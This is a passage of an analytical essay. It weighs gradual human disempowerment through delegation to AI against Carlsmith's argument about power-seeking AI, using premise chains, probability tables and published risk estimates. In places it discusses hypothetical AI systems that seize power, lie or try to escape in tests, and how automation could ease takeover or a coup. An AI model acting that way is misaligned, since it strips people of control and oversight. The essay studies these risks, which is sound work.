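The country hands over all three, legally and democratically, although everyone would have voted against handing them over together. People have even less chance to judge real delegation as a whole, because most of it never comes to a vote.

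If people chose the overall outcome with full knowledge, Carlsmith's concern would no longer apply, but Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe makes no exception for choices. A generation could knowingly give up humanity's long-term potential for a century of luxury, without the consent of the people who came later. People who understand their options tend to avoid terrible ones, so an informed choice is good evidence that the outcome is not terrible, but it is not a guarantee. The choice would be safer if later generations could undo it.

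### Losing influence in comfort

Kulveit and colleagues believe that even relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but lose their share of influence, could be enough for a catastrophe. They write, citing Ord, that it would be an enormous loss of human potential if humanity could no longer direct the world's resources toward its chosen ends, even if living standards never fell below today's. They are less sure about culture, where they say a relative loss of influence is not obviously bad in itself, though it would leave people less able to steer what comes next.

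Ord's definition supports these premises only if we settle some questions he left open. Carlsmith reports that Ord deliberately does not say how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. One simple approach is to call something a catastrophe when the best future still open to us is worth only a small fraction of the best one we could have reached before. Carlsmith objects that a very good future may be open to a totalitarian regime only in the sense that the regime could choose it, just as he could jump out of a window but won't. On this approach, a comfortable population that could take back control but never will has lost none of its potential.

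The alternative is to ask how much less we should expect from the future after the event. By that test, the comfortable population may have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it is so unlikely to use its options. But Carlsmith points out the odd consequence that if astronomers discovered the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the discovery would also count as a catastrophe, since we should then expect less from the future. His own loose definition, which counts only the futures realistically open to civilisation, falls between the two. For delegation, the word "realistically" brings back the dispute about permanence, because good futures remain within realistic reach if people have a fair chance of regaining their influence.

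The size of the loss also depends on how one thinks value grows with resources. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while the share that people control shrinks from all of it to 1%. People are then ten times richer than today. If value grows in proportion to resources, they have 1% of what they could have had, which is a catastrophe. If instead each tenfold increase is worth as much as the one before, they get one of three possible increases and lose two thirds of the possible gain. That is a serious loss, but it is harder to call it the destruction of humanity's potential. Someone who thinks a good life needs only limited resources might see hardly any loss.

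What happens to the other 99% also matters. Kulveit and colleagues mention a possibility raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which civilisation keeps growing but no longer contains any conscious beings to enjoy it. If the 99% goes to such a civilisation, nearly all of the future's value may be lost. Much of it may remain if the 99% goes to conscious beings with good lives, and Ord's definition allows for this, because he would include new kinds of moral agents under "humanity".

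Carlsmith considers several reasons to be optimistic about a future run by AI systems. He is not convinced that all sufficiently intelligent agents come to want the same good things. A system programmed to lose at chess, for example, will not discover as it becomes more intelligent that it ought to win. He also doesn't trust powerful systems to be kind for strategic reasons, given what intelligent and strategic humans have done to one another. But he allows that the systems might be conscious, happy or partly aligned with human wishes.

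He discusses these possibilities for systems that have seized power against people's wishes, and gives them little weight. They deserve more weight for systems that got their authority from people and still do as their users ask. Such systems would presumably go on serving human wants to some extent, even if nobody controlled the overall outcome. So his 95% is probably too high for disempowerment that leaves people comfortable. This reasoning doesn't extend to extinction, since the people would be gone however they had lost their influence.

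How bad this future would be also depends on what it is compared with. Christiano expects honest disagreement about whether the long-term purposes of the AI systems in his first scenario are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. People do not steer the world very deliberately now. Losing their influence would matter less if they would otherwise have used it to fight wars or entertain themselves than if they would have grown wiser. Carlsmith's case for keeping control depends on people using the time to grow wiser.

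However, their position would be insecure even if they were comfortable. People who have lost their influence stay rich only as long as the systems and institutions around them keep providing for them, and if that support stopped, they would have no way to make it resume. Someone who denies that relative disempowerment is a catastrophe can therefore still agree that it would leave people at risk of absolute disempowerment.

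## Adding delegation to the argument and to its probabilities

If people could permanently lose their influence through delegation alone, the roughly 5% that Carlsmith got by multiplying his six credences leaves out part of the risk. Readers can more easily estimate and debate the size of that part if the argument about delegation has the same form as his, with each step assuming that the earlier ones are true.

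### The delegation argument in premises

One can rearrange the claims of Kulveit and colleagues into such a chain. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to use AI instead of people in most of the work that gives people influence over the economy, culture and states.
2. There are strong incentives to replace people in this work, and institutions largely act on them.
3. People's influence falls as they do less of the work, because ownership, government transfers, votes and AI advisers do not make up for the loss.
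4. People fail to stop or reverse this before ~all of humanity has lost its influence.
5. The loss is permanent.
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe.

If all six premises are true, an existential catastrophe happens even if no AI system ever seeks power. Like Carlsmith's chain, this one leaves out some of the concerns behind it, including the claim that AI systems may pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do.

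| Step in the delegation argument | Closest premise in Carlsmith | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace people | Premise 1 | The systems need not plan or understand power, but they must be good enough at most kinds of influential work |
| Incentives favour replacement | Premise 2 | The incentives are to widen the systems' authority as well as to build them |
| Influence falls with participation | None | New |
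| Correction fails | Part of premise 5 | The systems do not resist correction |
| The loss is permanent | Part of premise 5 | Something other than power-seeking AI has to keep people from recovering |
| The loss is a catastrophe | Premise 6 | People may be comfortable, and no machine imposed the outcome |

Premise 1 and the first step of the delegation argument overlap, but neither implies the other. If AI outperforms the best human hackers and strategists by 2070 but still can't replace most judges, managers and teachers, Premise 1 would be true and the first step of the delegation argument would be false.

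The new step replaces premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith has to explain why AI systems would end up with power that nobody meant them to have. In the delegation argument, people hand the power over, so the argument instead needs an explanation of why they could not protect themselves with whatever influence they had left.

David Duvenaud described the problem of correction as a race in an interview with Robert Wiblin, which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. People now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating, and he expects the ability to coordinate to improve while human influence declines. People might still have enough influence to shape a global agreement when one becomes possible, or machines might outcompete them first and coordinate afterwards.

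The date 2070 suits this argument less well than it suits Carlsmith's. Duvenaud expects that people might lose influence for a long time while living in luxury, because goods and services would be cheap. He thinks the frightening phase would begin only once the machine economy had doubled so many times that people had to compete with machines for land, energy or some other scarce basic resource. If that happened in 2100, the loss might already be irreversible by 2070, even though few people would have noticed anything wrong. Anyone forecasting for 2070 therefore has to judge whether people will have passed the point of no return by then, which nobody could easily check at the time.

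### Widening the definition or adding a second route

One way to bring delegation into Carlsmith's argument is to widen "power-seeking" to include power that a system receives without seeking it. Another is to keep his premises unchanged and add the delegation argument as a second route to catastrophe.

Widening the definition keeps everything in a single argument and removes some awkward distinctions. It would no longer matter whether a benefits system recommends a larger role for itself because its designers chose its objective badly or because they wanted to sell more of their product. If power-seeking and delegation both contributed to a loss of control, nobody would have to decide how much was due to each.

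However, almost any useful machine receives some power, including autopilots and the software that decides how much electricity a power station should produce. If receiving power counted as seeking it, it would be nearly impossible to build a useful APS system that did not seek power, and premise 3 would be close to certain. Changing Carlsmith's credence in premise 3 from 40% to 100%, and leaving his others alone, raises the product from 5.1% to 12.8% without any new evidence about AI. The credences in premises 4 and 5 would then have to come down, but Carlsmith's reasons for his figures would be little help in deciding how far, because they concern systems that take power against people's wishes.

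The wider definition would also be harder to test. Carlsmith expects developers to try to provoke misaligned power-seeking in contained environments, where they can see whether a system lies or tries to escape. These tests could not show how much authority a ministry will give the same system five years after buying it.

A second option is to leave Carlsmith's terms and credences unchanged and keep the delegation argument separate. Evidence that a new training method stops AI systems from lying would then bear mainly on his premises, and evidence about who approves loans or drafts laws mainly on the delegation argument. The drawback is that "influence" and "participation" are much vaguer than "a trillion dollars of damage".

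Several people, including two of Duvenaud's co-authors, are trying to reduce this vagueness with a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of questions that forecasters could answer. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it. One of his suggestions was to track sexually transmitted diseases, but a sharp fall could mean either that people had withdrawn into virtual reality or that public health had improved. The human share of GDP looks like a better measure, but if governments promised people a fixed share, hybrids of humans and AI would have a reason to claim that they were human. Duvenaud also compares people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day, and that takes each meal as evidence that the farmer is on its side until he kills it.

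Some parts of the argument are easier to measure. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, distinguishes a "machine economy" from a "human economy". The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes health care, farming, education and entertainment. Statisticians could track whether the machine economy was growing at the expense of the human one. This would help with the economic part of the argument but would be of little use for the parts about culture and the state.

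Duvenaud is also helping to build language models that learn only from text written before a certain year, such as 1930. Researchers could have such a model predict the headlines of 1940, improve their method until it predicted the past well, and then use it to forecast the future. So far, later text keeps getting into the training data. He accepts that history may be speeding up, which would make the future harder to predict than the past.

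Adding a second route seems the better fix, because it confines the vagueness to the new premises. The simplest way to avoid counting the same future twice is to count a future as a delegation catastrophe only if at least one of Carlsmith's premises 1 to 5 is false.

### Where Carlsmith's chain stops

An appendix to Carlsmith's report lists the ways things could go well, each of which would stop his argument at one of its premises. APS systems might not be feasible by 2070 (35%). If they are, there might not be strong incentives to build them (20%), and so on through the other premises.

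To stop at premise 3, for example, the chain has to get past the first two premises and then fail, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 31%. From that point on, the chain counts no risk at all. With a second route, the total becomes:

Total risk = P(all six premises) + the sum, over premises 1 to 5, of P(chain stops there) × P(delegation catastrophe, given that it stops there)

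Premise 6 is not in the sum, for the same reason that it plays no part in the definition of a gap.

Suppose delegation has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when premise 3 is the first to fail, and no chance when another premise fails first. Premise 3 is the first to fail with probability 0.31, so delegation adds 0.31 × 0.05, or about 1.6 percentage points, and the total rises from 5.1% to 6.7%. The 5% is invented and only illustrates the size of the effect. The table uses invented chances for the other premises too.

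| Chain stops at | Probability | Invented chance of a delegation catastrophe | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 35.0% | 1% | 0.4 |
| Premise 2 | 13.0% | 5% | 0.7 |
| Premise 3 | 31.2% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Premise 4 | 7.3% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Premise 5 | 8.1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Premise 6 | 0.3% | Not counted | 0 |
| Nowhere (all six true) | 5.1% | Not needed | 0 |

These figures add 3.1 percentage points before rounding, for a total of 8.2%. The chance is low for premise 1 because some people would probably keep their power if AI never beat the best humans. It is low for premise 5 because people who had just contained a trillion-dollar AI disaster would probably be reluctant to hand over more. Someone could reasonably disagree with either guess.

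The premise 3 row affects the total most, and it covers more varied futures than it may seem to. Premise 3 could be false because safe systems are easy to build, or because testing exposes most unsafe systems before anyone wants to deploy them. In the second case, there might be few APS systems to receive authority. Where safe systems are plentiful, the chance of a delegation catastrophe depends mostly on whether aligned AI would prevent the loss.

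Small differences of opinion about the six steps have a large effect on the result. If each step in the delegation argument has a 60% chance, the chance of all six together is 4.7%, close to the invented 5%. At 40% each, the result is 0.4%, and at 80% it is 26%. In the premise 3 row alone, the 40% estimates would add about a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and the 80% estimates would add about eight points. For that row to add as much risk as Carlsmith's whole chain, the combined chance would have to be about 16%.

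These weights all come from the credences Carlsmith published in 2021. He did not publish new credences for each premise with his later, higher estimate, so nobody can update the table to match it. His allowance of one or two percentage points for scenarios outside the premises would be additional, because it covers only power-seeking.

### When delegation makes a takeover easier

Delegation can also increase the risk within Carlsmith's argument. Suppose AI systems already run most factories, banks and weapons when some of them begin to seek power. Correcting the problem would then be harder, and someone might raise the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 60%. The product of the six probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%.

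These extra 2.6 points do not expose a gap, since all six premises are true in the futures they represent. Those futures were previously in the premise 5 row, whose probability falls from 8.1% to 5.4%. Using the old table after this change would count some futures twice.

Carlsmith had already considered that automated infrastructure is easier for misaligned systems to control, so the increase to 60% is justified only if he gave delegation too little weight.

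Duvenaud thinks a mixture of gradual and sudden loss is most likely. He expects people to lose influence gradually until, perhaps, machines make up much of the military or people have lost touch with how the state works. Then something faster happens, such as an alignment failure or a coup. He argues that automation would make a coup easier. Today, someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president still has to persuade the soldiers, and anyone who knows a soldier can call and ask whether it is true. A few people with administrator access to an army of robots would not need to persuade anyone.

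Only an alignment failure would belong in Carlsmith's argument. A coup would leave some people in power, so neither argument would cover it, however bad it was for everyone else. If Duvenaud is right about the most likely course of events, much of the danger from delegation would be reflected in higher credences in premises 4 and 5, and the second route would cover only the rest.

### Published estimates

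Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" but give no probability. Others, including Davidson in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, have published probabilities, but they use very different definitions.

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 50%, in addition to 35% for losing control of an early AGI system | People gradually cede control to AGI, and humanity dies out | Most likely between 2040 and 2050 |
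| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Nearly everything he values has been destroyed, whatever the cause | 2100 |
| Davidson | A tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment | Everyone loses power although people have solved technical alignment | No date |

Critch's 50% is the only one of these figures that is both a probability and specific to a gradual loss of control. In 2024 he gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. The 50% is his estimate of the chance that companies would then automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and that pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict would kill everyone. He gives another 35% to losing control of an early system, which leaves humanity a 15% chance of survival. If humanity survives the first AGI systems, the chance of extinction by the gradual route is therefore 50/65,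 or 77%.

Critch attributes the process to what he calls successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some people accept this because they dislike humanity or think of AI as its children, and others because they care more about short-term goals. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. Their AI systems might obey them perfectly, so better alignment would not solve the problem.

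This argument differs from Kulveit and colleagues', in which nobody needs to accept human extinction. It also depends heavily on a small minority getting its way against people who would strongly prefer to live. Critch bases his view partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he concludes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are willing to see humanity replaced. Even if that estimate is accurate, it is not evidence that they would prevail.

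In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only a total. His definition of doom does not require extinction and would include a future in which people had been forced to upload their minds as poor copies that nobody ever ran. He would also almost count a future full of interesting new beings as doom if he, his family and most of humanity had died.

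If Duvenaud thought that a future shaped by competition was good in itself, he would lower his estimate from 70–80% to 5–10%, mostly for the chance that one stable power locks in bad values. At least 60 points of his estimate therefore depend on what he counts as a good future. Carlsmith puts that judgement in premise 6 and gives it 95%. Two people could agree on everything that will happen to humanity and still publish figures that differ by a factor of ten. Duvenaud also warned that nobody should put much weight on his view of whether competition will win out.

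Applying Davidson's ratio of one tenth to Carlsmith's 5.1% gives about half a percentage point. If all of that fell in the premise 3 row, the chance of a delegation catastrophe in that row would be about 1.6%, a third of the invented 5%. The conversion is rough because Davidson did not say how likely he thought the other catastrophes were, and because premise 3 can be false without anyone having solved alignment.

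### Why the estimates do not add up

Adding Critch's 50% to Carlsmith's 5% does not give a total risk of 55%, because the two figures rest on incompatible assumptions. Carlsmith leaves a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070, whereas Critch is fairly confident that AGI will arrive in the 2020s. Some of the futures in Critch's 50% might also involve misaligned systems seeking power, and Carlsmith may already have counted those.

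Critch's 50% also depends on his 35% estimate for losing control of early systems. If he lowered that estimate to Carlsmith's 5% but still believed that the gradual route would kill humanity in 77% of the remaining futures, his figure for the gradual route would rise to 73%, because humanity would more often survive long enough to face it.

To combine the two arguments properly, one person has to estimate the probability of a delegation catastrophe at each point where Carlsmith's chain stops, using the same outcome and date throughout. Nobody has published such estimates. Critch's 77% is the nearest substitute for the premise 3 row, where it would add 24 percentage points, compared with half a point for Davidson's ratio. Critch counts only extinction and expects it by about 2050, which should make his figure smaller, so differences in definition cannot explain the gap. The disagreement is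 about whether people with obedient AI systems would let delegation continue until it killed them.
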